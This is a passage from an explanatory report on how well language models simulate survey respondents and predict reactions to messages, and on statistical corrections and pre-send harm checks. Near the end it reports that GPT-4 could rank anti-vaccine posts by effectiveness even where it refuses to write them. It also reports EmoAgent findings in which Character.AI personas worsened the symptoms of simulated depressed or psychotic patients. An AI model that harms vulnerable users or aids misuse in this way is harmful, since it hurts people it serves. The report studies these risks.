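The way they built their simulated people might explain the difference in results. Shor and colleagues used profiles of real survey participants, so party and ideology went together as they do in real life. Morris and colleagues started from census records and used separate statistical models to assign each person's party, ideology and past vote. For example, a town might be half Republican and half Democratic, with everybody voting for their own party. If a program assigns party and vote independently, each with a 50% chance, half of the simulated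 Republicans will have voted for a Democrat. A language model given such a profile will reasonably predict mixed opinions.

The totals would still be right for the town and for any demographic group that the statistical models took into account. This fits a result that Morris and colleagues call paradoxical. Their simulation didn't pull Black voters, young people or college graduates towards an even split, though all three groups lean heavily Democratic. One way to test this explanation would be to look only at simulated Republicans who had also voted Republican.

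We still don't know why one study found the largest errors among Democrats and the others found them among Republicans. The studies used different models and asked different questions, in different years. GPT-5 mini's errors were largest for independents, so the choice of model clearly matters, but we can't tell from the published results how much of the difference is due to the model and how much to the questions or the year.

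### Race and rare combinations

Pew's twins were also especially error-prone for Black adults. Verasight's first and simplest simulation, which used GPT-4o-mini, was off by roughly 15 points on average for the opinions of Black and Hispanic respondents, and by as much as 30 points for some small groups. Some of that error is noise in the human answers. If a survey includes only 50 people from a group, a percentage near 50 will be off by 5 to 6 points on average by chance alone. In Verasight's later system, the errors for racial and age groups were mostly in the high single digits, smaller than the errors for any political party.

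Pollsters have the most reason to simulate respondents from groups that are hard to survey, because they may find only a handful of real ones. Shor and colleagues conclude that the models do substantially worse for these groups, such as Black Republicans. Their detailed figures, available only for GPT-3.5 Turbo, are less clear-cut. The table shows the average error across the 30 policy questions and how often the simulation correctly predicted which side had the majority.

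| | Average error, in points | Right majority |
|---|---|---|
| White Democrats | 16.5 | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 20.8 | 90% |
| White independents | 16.5 | 67% |
| Black independents | 18.9 | 83% |
| White Republicans | 29.0 | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 26.9 | 50% |

The average error for Black Republicans was slightly smaller than for white Republicans. Being a Republican raised the error much more than being Black did. But for Black Republicans, the simulation predicted the wrong majority on half of the questions.

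Both results can be true if Black Republicans are more evenly divided. A simulation that understates support by 27 points would still get the majority right in a group where real support is 90%, since it would predict 63%, but would get it wrong where real support is 60%, since it would predict 33%. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so some of their measured majorities may also be wrong by chance. The evidence supports caution about rare combinations, but it doesn't show that errors grow steadily as a group gets rarer.

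### Education, income and moderate views

Peng and colleagues trained a program to predict the accuracy of each person's digital twin from the person's answers to 14 demographic questions, then varied one characteristic at a time. Twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, or moderate religious attendance.

They call this representation bias, and the model may have learned more about better-off people. But the pattern could also have other causes. For example, suppose every twin answers 4 on a seven-point scale. That answer is exactly right for a moderate who answers 4 and off by 3 points for someone who answers 1 or 7. Moderates would then have the most accurate twins even if the model had learned nothing about them.

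Something similar could explain the result for education. The twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly, and if people with more education do so more often, they would agree with their twins more often because both are right. People in some groups may also answer less consistently when asked twice, which would limit how accurately any forecaster could predict their answers. Comparing the model's accuracy for each group with that group's test-retest agreement would show how much of the difference between groups comes from the model.

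Earlier findings match those of Peng and colleagues on social class, but not on politics. In their review, Shor and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Qu and Wang, which found that models predict the opinions of educated, upper-class, liberal white American men most accurately. They also cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues that found large mismatches for older adults, Mormons and widowed people.

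### Answers and effects can favour different groups

In the study of 70 American experiments by Ashokkumar and colleagues, GPT-4's predictions were somewhat more accurate for white and for Republican participants. That study tested predictions of how much a message changes answers, whereas Pew, Verasight, and Shor and colleagues tested predictions of the answers themselves, which may explain the apparent contradiction with the other results for Republicans.

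Errors that don't depend on the message cancel out when its effect is calculated, so a model can be worse at predicting what Republicans think and still be better at predicting how a message will change their views. This removes the contradiction but doesn't explain why effects would be more predictable for Republicans than for Democrats.

Sample size partly explains why predictions appear more accurate for white participants than for Black participants. A representative American sample contains several times as many white people as Black people, so the measured effects for Black participants are noisier, which lowers the highest correlation any forecaster can reach. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point in both groups, and the measured effects have a typical error of 0.5 points among white participants. In a group one fifth as large, the typical error is √5 times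 as big, or about 1.1 points. A forecaster who predicted every true effect perfectly would then reach a correlation of about 0.89 for white participants and 0.67 for Black participants. A fair comparison between the groups has to correct for this difference in noise.

Sample size is less likely to explain the difference between the parties, because such samples usually contain similar numbers of Republicans and Democrats. Messages may affect Republicans in more varied or more obvious ways, but the difference is so far unexplained.

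### From one country to another

Most of the evidence on simulated respondents comes from the United States. Models did worse in some of the tests elsewhere, such as the survey of 63 countries, where they were less accurate than a lookup table. That survey asked different questions from the American one, so the gap can't be attributed to nationality alone. Models also made very large errors on the vaccination trials in Ghana and Sweden.

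The climate experiment analysed by Li and Ji allows a better comparison, because people in 62 countries saw the same messages and answered the same questions. With the original prompt, a country's wealth and similar characteristics did not consistently predict how accurate the simulation was. Differences linked to these characteristics appeared with the two improved prompts, one that included real answers from similar people and one based on a psychological theory.

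With both prompts, the simulated answers became more realistic mainly in advantaged countries. Improvements were larger in members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and in countries with more internet users, better English skills and less inequality. These larger improvements were between 0.6 and 2.0 points on a 100-point scale. The result for English was less certain with the prompt that contained real answers.

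However, none of the characteristics the researchers examined was associated with a larger gain in accuracy at predicting the messages' effects, under either prompt. An organisation that tuned its prompt until the simulated answers looked right would therefore see the most progress in rich countries, and might wrongly conclude that the predicted effects there were now reliable. These results are for GPT-4o-mini.

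A model that predicts a country's answers well may not predict effects there well. Li and Ji listed the ten countries where answers were predicted most accurately and the ten where effects were. Only Chile, China and Portugal were on both lists. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 62 countries would share one or two names on average. The lists of the ten worst-predicted countries shared only Morocco.

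Differences between countries also accounted for 12% to 16% of the variation in errors on predicted effects, compared with about 1% for errors on predicted answers. Part of this gap may come from the experiment's design, which compares all 11 messages in each country with the same group of people who saw no message. If that group happened to plant unusually few trees, all 11 messages would look more effective than they were, and the model's predicted effects for that country would all seem inaccurate. Even so, accurate predictions of effects in one country give little reason to expect equally accurate predictions in another.

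Models may have less information about some countries, which could explain the gradient with internet use and English, but Li and Ji's analysis suggests a more mechanical reason for part of it. The size of the improvement depended largely on a country's true average answer and on the model's initial error, both of which may differ between rich and poor countries.

### What a reader will find offensive

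There is little evidence that a sender worried about causing offence would get better predictions by adding the reader's race, age or sex to the prompt. In a small test, Wang and colleagues asked people of different races, and models playing people of those races, to explain whether they found three messages toxic: one that was vulgar, one in African American English, and one that made a hostile remark about race and government benefits. The researchers chose this task because earlier work suggested that race would matter.

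Identity made very little difference to the answers, so the test couldn't show whether the models had learned what a particular group finds offensive. It also used only three messages, which is too few to show that race makes no difference to offence in general.

Even accurate knowledge about groups may add little to a forecast for one person. Suppose that a joke offends 30% of one group and 20% of another, and that the groups are the same size. A model that doesn't know the reader's group can only say 25%, and one that does can say 30% or 20%. Using the Brier score, where lower is better, the average improves only from 0.1875 to 0.185:

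without the group: 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875

with the group: (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 2 = 0.185

Most people in both groups are not offended, so a prompt that asks for the most likely reaction gets the same answer for both. Knowing the group is more useful for a mailing. If 1,000 people in each group receive the joke, the sender can expect to offend about 300 in the first and 200 in the second.

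Background information about readers improves a forecast more when groups differ sharply, or when it includes something more relevant to the subject than race or age. Someone who has had a stillbirth will react very differently to a joke about it, and a model can't identify that person from demographic details. But extra information doesn't always help. In the test of emotional reactions by Yang and colleagues, described earlier, GPT-5.1 did no better when it had a personality profile of the readers.

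Telling a model the reader's identity can also lead it to caricature the reader. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as a Black woman, some of its answers began with "Hey girl!" or "Oh, honey". A forecast based on such a caricature may reflect the stereotype more than the reader's likely reaction.

### Text about people and text by them

Wang and colleagues trace one kind of error to how identity appears in writing. People rarely state their race or disability when they write about something else. When a text mentions that someone is blind, the writer is often sighted, so a model told to speak as a blind person may reproduce what sighted people imagine about blind people.

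To test this, the researchers asked members of a group to answer for themselves and outsiders to answer as they thought a member would. They then measured whether the models' answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders', using six measures and four models, for a total of 24 comparisons per question.

On questions about what life is like for the group, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 26 or 27 for women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision, and only 15 for white people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, one model began, "While I may not be able to visually observe the nuances".

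The result for white people shows that this problem isn't limited to minorities. Wang and colleagues suggest that white Americans rarely remark on being white, so others write much of the text that mentions it. The harm may still be greater for groups that outsiders have often spoken for, such as disabled people.

The best evidence for their explanation comes from a change to the prompt. Writers sign their names but rarely label themselves by race. When the researchers replaced "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the models' answers often moved closer to those of real Black men. The same happened for Black women and, less consistently, for white people. There were exceptions. The names may have worked partly by making race less prominent in the prompt, so that the models wrote about it less.

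### Other proposed causes

A simpler explanation is that models' training text contains the most information about the people who write most of the internet. Wang and colleagues note that 37% of the world's population has never been online, and that some cultures pass on knowledge by speech rather than writing. The greater accuracy of twins of educated and wealthier Americans fits this explanation, as does the pattern Li and Ji found with their improved prompts. But both results have other possible explanations, and with the original prompt Li and Ji found no consistent advantage for rich countries. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on text from different populations, which none of these studies did.

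Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of variety within groups to the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting likely text. This explanation seems incomplete. As the discussion of fine-tuning showed, a model scores best on that objective when it gives each answer the probability with which people choose it, which would preserve the variety. The objective may still fail in practice, because a model can't learn how much a group's members differ if their texts don't show who belongs to it.

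Making the output more random doesn't solve the problem either. When the researchers raised GPT-4's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, its answers turned into nonsense before they became as varied in meaning as people's.

Safety training is another possible cause. After the initial training, companies teach models to be helpful, polite and inoffensive, which could make every simulated person sound agreeable in the same way. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which had this kind of training, gave especially uniform answers. But one of the four models was trained on examples with the moralising removed, and its answers were also less varied than people's. So safety training can't be the only cause, although it may make the problem worse.

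Safety training may also influence which opinions models express. Peng and colleagues found that the twins trusted other people more than the people they simulated did, and were more willing to pay taxes for health care. Predictions were also less accurate where one answer looked more socially acceptable. Someone whose honest reaction is rude or unpopular may therefore be harder to simulate, whatever group they belong to. Peng and colleagues name the training text, training on human feedback and the company's hidden instructions to the model as possible sources, but their data can't separate the effects of these. Comparing one model's predictions before and after safety training would help isolate that training's effect.

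### People whom the tests leave out

All these comparisons need human answers, so they cover only people whom researchers can recruit. Wang and colleagues chose their groups partly based on who was available on a commercial survey platform. The youngest members of Generation Z were 10 at the time of their study, but they could recruit only those aged 18 or over. Verasight's simulated population consists of adult citizens, so it excludes children and immigrants without citizenship. Neither study's error rate shows how well a model predicts a 12-year-old's reaction to a message from a teacher.

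People in crisis are also largely missing from the samples. Someone who has just lost a child or is thinking about suicide is unlikely to be filling in a paid questionnaire. If such people are included, the results don't show them separately, and a typical demographic profile wouldn't identify them. The same goes for people who can't read well, have dementia or never go online.

Wang and colleagues accept that simulation may be justified where taking part in a study would expose people to distressing material. This applies most strongly to children and people in crisis, because testing upsetting drafts on them could hurt them. But for the same reason, there are hardly any real answers from these groups to check the simulation against.

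## Correcting predictions with a small amount of human data

Real people's answers can correct a model's errors if those errors follow a pattern. A sender can use the results of past experiments to rescale a new prediction, which requires no new data, or show the new message to some real people and compare their answers with the model's predictions to measure its error.

### Shrinking the predicted effects

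The simplest correction, shrinkage, multiplies every predicted effect by a number below 1. In the archive of 70 American experiments, Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects, by a factor of about two, which suggests multiplying its predictions by about 0.5. An organisation that has tested messages before can calculate its own factor. If pᵢ is the predicted effect of past message i and tᵢ is its measured effect, the factor that gives the smallest total squared error is

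k = Σ pᵢtᵢ / Σ pᵢ²

Suppose a model predicted that a charity's last three leaflets would raise support for a policy by 2, 4 and 6 points, and experiments then measured effects of 2, 1 and 3 points. The factor is

k = (2 × 2 + 4 × 1 + 6 × 3) / (2² + 4² + 6²) = 26/56 = 0.46

If the model predicts 5 points for the next leaflet, the corrected prediction is 0.46 × 5, or 2.3 points.

For the three old leaflets, shrinking the predictions reduces the total squared error from 18 to 1.9. Predicting no effect for any of them would have given an error of 14, which is better than the raw predictions but much worse than the shrunken ones. The 1.9 is too optimistic, though, because the shrinking factor was calculated from the same three leaflets. A fairer test would calculate the factor from some past messages and try it on others.

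Shrinking the predicted effects doesn't change how the leaflets rank, so it only helps with decisions that depend on the size of an effect, such as whether a leaflet is worth the postage.

The main danger is using a correction factor in a setting it doesn't fit. Halving the effects predicted by Park and colleagues' demographic simulations would still have left them about four times too large, and halving would have worsened the underestimate that Shao and colleagues found with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

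The right factor can differ widely between models, even for the same intervention. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* fine-tuned four models on earlier vaccination experiments and surveys, then had them predict the effect of a cash payment in a Swedish trial. They predicted changes of 45, 20, 8 and −5 percentage points, and the measured effect was 4.7. The first three predictions needed factors of about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and no positive factor could correct the fourth. A factor is therefore only trustworthy for the model, prompt, audience and kind of outcome it came from.

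### Measuring the error on real people

The second correction is prediction-powered estimation. The researcher has the model predict the answers of many people, asks a few real people from the same population, and measures how far the model's predictions for those few were off:

corrected average = (average prediction for the many) + (average of real answer minus prediction for the few)

In this invented example, a hospital wants to know how upsetting its patients would find a draft letter, on a scale from 1 to 7. A language model's predictions for 10,000 patients average 3.5. The hospital then picks five patients at random and asks them to read and rate the letter.

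| Patient | Real rating | Prediction | Real minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| Average | 4.0 | 3.2 | +0.8 |

The model's predictions for these five are too low by 0.8 on average, so the corrected average is 3.5 + 0.8 = 4.3.

The five real ratings average 4.0, but the model predicts that these five patients are harder to upset than patients in general. The formula therefore raises their average by the difference between the two predictions, giving 4.0 + (3.5 − 3.2) = 4.3. This adjustment only makes sense if the model can predict who is easily upset; otherwise it adds noise.

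Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a version with a weight, λ, for how far to trust the model:

corrected average = (real average) + λ × (average prediction for the many − average prediction for the few)

A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the first formula. With very many predictions, the best weight is

λ = r × (standard deviation of real answers / standard deviation of predictions)

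where r is the correlation between predictions and real answers across people. For the five patients, r is 0.19 and the standard deviations are 1.58 and 0.84, so λ is 0.36 and the estimate is 4.0 + 0.36 × 0.3, or 4.1. A weight of 1 would have been slightly worse than ignoring the model, because the errors in the last column vary more than the ratings do (a variance of 2.7, compared with 2.5). In general, with very many predictions, full weight helps only if the predictions' standard deviation is less than 2r times that of the real answers. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) gives the same warning, that uncalibrated use of poor predictions can make an estimate less precise. In practice, five people would be far too few to work out r or λ.

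The researcher estimates the effect of a message by making this correction separately for people who saw the message and people who didn't, then subtracting one result from the other.

With enough data, the method gives an estimate that is right on average, however biased the model's predictions are. Hullman and colleagues contrast this with the common practice of showing that a model matched people in one study and then trusting it in another. They cite a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but the regression estimate based on them was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This happened because the errors in the labels were related to what the regression was studying.

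The guarantee holds only if the few real people come from the same population as the people whose reactions are being predicted, and the model has not learned from their answers. If the hospital asks for volunteers and mostly hears from patients with a grievance, the correction will make patients in general look more aggrieved than they are. The answers must also be about this letter. Ratings of last year's letter measure the model's error on that letter, which may be a useful guide if the two letters are similar, but the guarantee no longer applies.

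### What a prediction is worth in real people

How much the predictions add to a human sample depends almost entirely on r. Let σ be the standard deviation of real answers and s that of the predictions. If the researcher has so many predictions that their average is practically exact, only the n real people contribute noise, and the variance of the corrected average is

(σ² − 2λrσs + λ²s²) / n

This is smallest when λ = rσ/s, which gives σ²(1 − r²)/n. A plain average of m real answers has a variance of σ²/m. The two are equal when

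m = n / (1 − r²)

| Correlation across people (r) | 100 real answers count as |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.6 | 156 |
| 0.7 | 196 |

The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had an average correlation of 0.2, so adding them to a survey of 100 people would be like interviewing four more people. The much higher correlations for predicted effects, such as the 0.85 for GPT-4, shouldn't be used in this formula because they measure how well a model ranks experiments, whereas r measures how well it ranks people who answer the same question.

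Published gains have been modest. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas made the sample as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Another application, to two large social surveys, produced gains of up to 14%.

The Swedish vaccination trial was a similar case. There, the researchers had real outcomes for 1,657 people and treated another 4,972 as if only predictions were available. With N people who have only predictions, the formula becomes

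m = n / (1 − r² × N/(n + N))

and the gains came out almost exactly as it predicts, once r allowed for what the trial's own analysis already used. The largest gain was 15%, equivalent to about 250 more people. An ordinary regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines did about as well.

GPT-4o gained 6% to 11% in that trial even though its predicted vaccination rates were off by 10 to 16 points, because it was partly right about who was more likely to get vaccinated. The average gain fell from 10% to 2% when the researchers replaced the fine-tuned models' probabilities with simulated yes-or-no answers. Someone planning to correct predictions should therefore ask the model for probabilities rather than answers in character.

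A sender may also already have data that is more useful than a model's prediction, such as an earlier measurement of the same outcome. In a test on a technology platform, *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* found that predictions based on users' earlier activity added little when the earlier value of the outcome was already used. A company testing a reminder to log in, for example, could use how often each person logged in last month.

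### Calibrating three foreign-policy experiments

Zhu and colleagues corrected GPT-4o's simulated effects for three foreign-policy experiments with a quarter of the human answers, and the typical error halved, from 0.224 to 0.112. That makes the correction look more useful than it was, because almost all of the improvement came from the human answers. As described earlier, the simulated answers added very little to the same human answers used alone. Giving the simulated answers full weight even raised the average error, from 0.086 to 0.100. The method worked best when it gave them a weight of only about 0.11 to 0.12.

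They also tested whether simulated answers could correct estimates from a human sample that contained too many people of one kind. Across 120,000 skewed samples drawn at random, the correction moved the estimate in the right direction 54% of the time but often overshot, so it reduced the error only 41% of the time. The correction increased the average error for every experiment and sample size. To correct for a skewed sample, a model has to predict which kinds of people a treatment affects more, and GPT-4o had failed to do that in these experiments.

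### What an uncorrected average is worth

A sender with no human data can ask how many interviews the model's average replaces on its own. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer to a question differed from the real average by 0.352 standard deviations, averaged over 164 outcomes. The average of n randomly chosen people is typically off by σ/√n. The two errors are equal when

1/√n = 0.352, so n = 1/0.352² ≈ 8

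Peng and colleagues round this to ten, but even eight is too high, because 0.352 is an average of absolute gaps, while σ/√n is a root mean square, which is larger for the same set of errors. Using the average absolute gap for both gives about five people. Simulating more twins doesn't raise this number, because the error is mostly bias.

So the same twins can replace about eight interviews if the sender has none, and add the equivalent of about four to a survey of 100. A dozen randomly chosen readers will usually give a better estimate of a draft's average rating than thousands of uncorrected twins. This comparison applies to the level of the answers. Some of the bias may cancel out in estimates of a message's effect.

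*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) proposes a third measure, for predictions about individuals. It is the number of people whose data a conventional program needs to predict as well as the language model. That number was about 20 for hourly wages and about 600 for owning a home. Neither outcome is a reaction to a message, but the gap shows that the value of a model's predictions for one outcome is a poor guide to their value for another.

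### Choosing how many people to ask

To plan a survey, a researcher can work out how many people it would need without a model and multiply by 1 − r². If ratings of a letter have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the average should typically be within 0.1 of the truth, a survey without a model needs (1.5/0.1)², or 225, people. With very many model predictions, weighted well, the survey needs 216 people if r is 0.2 and 144 if r is 0.6.

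Small effects take far more people to detect. An experiment needs about 4,350 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that a leaflet raises support from 50% to 53%. Predictions that correlate with people's responses at r = 0.2 lower that to about 4,180. With only 50 people per group, the measured effect will typically be off by 10 points, or by 8 with predictions at r = 0.6, so the corrected estimate would be unbiased but too imprecise to be useful. A sender who can ask only 100 people may get a more accurate estimate by shrinking the model's predicted effect by a factor taken from similar past experiments, although the result will be somewhat biased.

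Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when several estimators of this kind become more precise, and how to divide a budget between people and predictions. These estimators are all unbiased if the researchers assign the message at random and draw the people with and without real answers from the same population. One refinement uses separate weights for people who receive the message and people who don't, which helps if the model predicts the second group's answers better.

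Another refinement is to have the model predict each person's answer both with and without the message. People who give high ratings without the message tend to give high ratings with it, so the difference between the two predictions varies less than either prediction does. If each prediction has a variance of 1 and the two correlate at 0.9, their difference has a variance of 0.2, compared with 2 for predictions about two unrelated people. The researcher then needs fewer simulated people, but predicting both answers can't make up for a low r.

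The software guide *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026) works through an example with a $5,000 budget, where each human answer costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. Spending the whole budget on human answers buys 1,000 of them and gives a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of 0.0595. The guide recommends collecting real answers from 970 people and using only predictions, two per person, for another 7,500. This lowers the standard error to 0.0431, about the same as interviewing 1,900 people.

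However, the guide uses invented data, in which the predictions correlate with the answers at roughly 0.6 to 0.8. At the correlation of 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found, those 970 people would count as 1,010 at most, ten more than if the whole budget were spent on interviews. Van Loon and Kanopka recommend a pilot study to measure how good the predictions are before choosing the split. A pilot of 100 people gives only a rough estimate, since a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.4.

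Choosing which people to ask can matter more than choosing whether to use a model. In the Ghanaian trial in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, everyone in a village received the same treatment, and neighbours tended to make the same decision about vaccination. The planned design took all its real answers from 45 villages. Spreading the same number of people over about 134 villages would have reduced the standard error by 31% to 41%, while the models' predictions gave no detectable gain under either design.

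### Why individual predictions stay wrong

All these corrections improve averages. If the hospital adds 0.8 to every patient's predicted rating, the average for the five patients becomes exactly right, but the typical miss for a single patient only falls from 1.6 points to 1.4. The order of the patients doesn't change, so the correlation is still 0.19. The model had already overestimated the second patient's rating by 1 point, and the correction increases that error to 1.8 points.

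Hullman and colleagues describe a more flexible correction that learns how the error depends on a person's characteristics. For example, it could raise predictions more for older patients than for younger ones if the hospital has enough real ratings from both groups. But it can only use characteristics in the data. If a patient's brother died on the ward mentioned in the letter, and the hospital's records don't link the patient to him, the correction won't make the prediction for that patient any more accurate.

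## Using predictions to check a message for harm before it is sent

In a pre-send check, the sender predicts how readers will react to a draft and uses the prediction to decide whether to send, revise or withhold it. The check is meant to find readers the message might hurt, such as a patient whose brother died on the ward. Senders who worry about harm are often worried about a reader like this, and correcting the predicted average reaction doesn't help that reader.

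### From draft to decision

Suppose a maternity service sends 100,000 texts a year inviting pregnant women to a free class. Its records are usually up to date, but about 1 woman in 1,000 has lost her pregnancy since she registered, and the text would distress her badly. (The numbers are invented.) A check could work like this:

1. A member of staff or a language model drafts the text.
2. The service lists the likely readers, including people the text isn't meant for, such as women who have recently miscarried.
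3. A language model predicts how distressed each reader would be with the text and without it.
4. A program compares the predicted harm with a limit that the service set before it saw any predictions.
5. Depending on the result, the service sends the text, revises it and repeats the check, withholds it, or asks a person to decide.

The limit depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the text harms a particular reader, h the loss if it does, and c the loss if the service withholds a harmless text:

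expected loss from sending = p × h

expected loss from withholding = (1 − p) × c

A message telling women about a class may distress some of them. If p is the probability that it will distress a particular woman, h is the harm of distressing her, and c is the harm of not telling a woman who would not have been distressed, then sending is the better choice when p is below c/(c + h). If distressing one woman is as bad as failing to tell 99 others about the class, the limit is 1%.

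The limits change if the service can also ask a person. Suppose a midwife can look up the woman's record and always decides correctly, and taking up her time is a fifth as bad as withholding a harmless text. The service should then send the text when p is below 0.2%, withhold it when p is above 80%, and ask the midwife in between. But this rule works only if the predictions can distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 3 in 1,000. The tests of language models described so far mostly measured averages, rankings and typical errors, which are little help in judging accuracy at probabilities that small.

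### Choosing a draft and deciding whether it is safe

Choosing the less harmful of two drafts requires only a correct ranking, but deciding whether a draft is safe to send requires an accurate estimate of how many readers it would upset. Suppose draft A would badly upset 40 readers in 1,000, draft B would badly upset 10, and the sender's limit is 5. A model that predicts 4 for A and 1 for B ranks them correctly but wrongly puts both within the limit.

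Choosing between drafts can go wrong if the model ranks them by the average reaction. Suppose 1,000 readers rate their distress from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest). Draft C gets a 2 from everybody. Draft D gets a 1 from 990 readers and a 7 from the other ten. D has the lower average, at 1.06 compared with 2.00, but it badly upsets ten people. A sender who wants to protect the worst-affected readers has to predict the extreme reactions, both to choose a draft and to decide whether to send one at all.

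Language models have been best at ranking reactions and worse at predicting their size and extremes. If nearly every simulated reader is happy with a draft, as in the near-universal answers that Smith reports, the sender learns nothing about the few real readers who will be unhappy with it.

### When harm is rare

Suppose the maternity service has a very good check that flags 90% of the women the text would harm and only 5% of the others.

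| | Text would harm her | Text would not harm her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are right, or about 2%.

The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = (s × b) / [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

where s is the share of harmful cases the check catches, f is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags, and b is how common harm is. If the text would harm 1 reader in 10, the same check would be right in 67% of its alarms, and at 1 in 100 it would be right in 15%. For half of the alarms to be right at 1 in 1,000, the check could flag no more than about 0.09% of the harmless cases.

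Whether 2% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If a midwife spends one minute on each flagged text, she needs 85 hours to stop 90 distressing ones, or a little under an hour per distressing text. Many hospitals would accept that to prevent serious distress, though probably not to prevent mild annoyance. If the service instead withholds every flagged text automatically, 4,995 women miss an invitation they might have wanted. Among the women whose texts raise no alarm, only about 1 in 9,500 would be harmed.

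A 90% catch rate is also much higher than current predictions are likely to achieve. Suppose predicted and real distress both follow bell curves, the most distressed 1 in 1,000 women are harmed, and the check flags the 5% with the highest predictions. To catch 90 of the 100 harmed women, predicted and real distress would have to correlate at about 0.75 across people. At 0.2, the average that Peng and colleagues found for digital twins, the check would catch about 16, compared with 5 if it flagged 5% of the women at random.

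Testing the text on real people can also miss rare harms. If the text harms 1 reader in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 readers has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including no one who would be harmed. The service would need about 3,000 readers for a 95% chance of including at least one such person.

In this example, the service would do better to improve its records, because a hospital that updates its mailing list after every miscarriage doesn't need to predict anybody's reaction. Most of the harm depends on whether a woman has had a miscarriage, and a language model that knows only her age and education can't work that out.

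### Do exaggerated effects make a check cautious?

GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones in the archive of 70 experiments. This suggests that if models also exaggerate how much a message upsets people, a check built on them would err on the safe side by raising too many alarms.

Models can also exaggerate good effects, which weakens this argument. If a hospital adds an apology to a harsh letter, a model that overestimates how much the apology soothes people will pass a letter it should have stopped. Some newer models have also underestimated effects. But the more serious problem is variance compression, which removes extreme reactions from the simulation.

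In this invented example, readers rate their distress from 0 to 10, and a rating above 7 counts as harm. The message raises average distress from 2.5 to 3.0, but the model doubles the effect and predicts 3.5. One simulation has 87% of the real spread, the figure Park and colleagues found for survey answers when the model had rich personal data. The other has 70%, the figure they found when it had only demographic facts.

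| | Average distress | Standard deviation | Readers above 7, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real readers | 3.0 | 1.50 | 383 |
| Simulation with rich data | 3.5 | 1.31 | 366 |
| Simulation with demographics | 3.5 | 1.05 | 43 |

The demographic simulation exaggerates the average harm but still misses almost nine in ten of the badly upset readers. The exaggeration helps a little, because with the correct average of 3.0 the simulation would have shown only 7 of them. With rich data, the two errors happen to cancel, but a sender couldn't know that without real answers for comparison.

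The figures also assume that distress follows a bell curve. But women who have miscarried are more like a separate group, and their reaction to the text has little to do with how much other readers' reactions vary. Even a simulation with the right spread of reactions could leave them out.

### Finding posts that put people off vaccines

Ashokkumar and colleagues tested something close to the ranking part of a pre-send check, although their concern was misuse. According to Bickley, they examined whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Bickley concludes that the model could help find the most effective harmful messages in an existing set, even if it refuses to write any.

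The human evidence came from *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024), which combined experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourced judgements and machine learning to estimate the effects of 13,206 vaccine-related links. That is fewer than 1.5 participants per link. A platform might want predictions because nobody can run a separate experiment of useful size on every post.

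A platform could use such a ranking to decide which posts its moderators read first. Posts at the bottom could still be harmful, because a ranking doesn't show where harm begins. The outcome measured was also people's stated intention to get vaccinated, not whether they did.

Ranking posts by their effect on each reader also ignores how many people see them. Suppose one post lowers vaccination by 2 percentage points among 10,000 readers, and another lowers it by 0.1 points among a million. The first prevents 200 vaccinations and the second 1,000. A check based only on the wording would flag the first post, even though the second does more damage.

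### Simulated patients

Testing upsetting messages on people in crisis could hurt them, so some researchers have used simulated patients instead. In *EmoAgent*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tested four popular characters on Character.AI, a website where users chat with fictional personalities. The characters included the Joker and a domineering chief executive called Alex Volkov, and each of the four had more than 5 million recorded interactions.

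GPT-4o played patients with depression, delusions or psychosis, using profiles based on a collection compiled by clinical psychologists. Each simulated patient answered a standard clinical questionnaire, talked with a character for ten rounds, and then answered the questionnaire again with the conversation in the prompt. The characters used two styles, one built for quick wit and one that mixed speed with more strategic reasoning. The table shows how often the patients' symptoms got worse, and each figure is based on 96 conversations.

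| | Quick-witted style | Strategic style |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 34.4% | 44.8% |
| Delusions | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Psychosis | 47.9% | 39.6% |

These rates count any increase in the score, even one point. The depression questionnaire runs from 0 to 27, and clinicians treat a rise of 5 points or more as meaningful. In the strategic style, 10.4% of conversations led to a rise that large. Volkov accounted for most of these rises, with 7 in 24 conversations.

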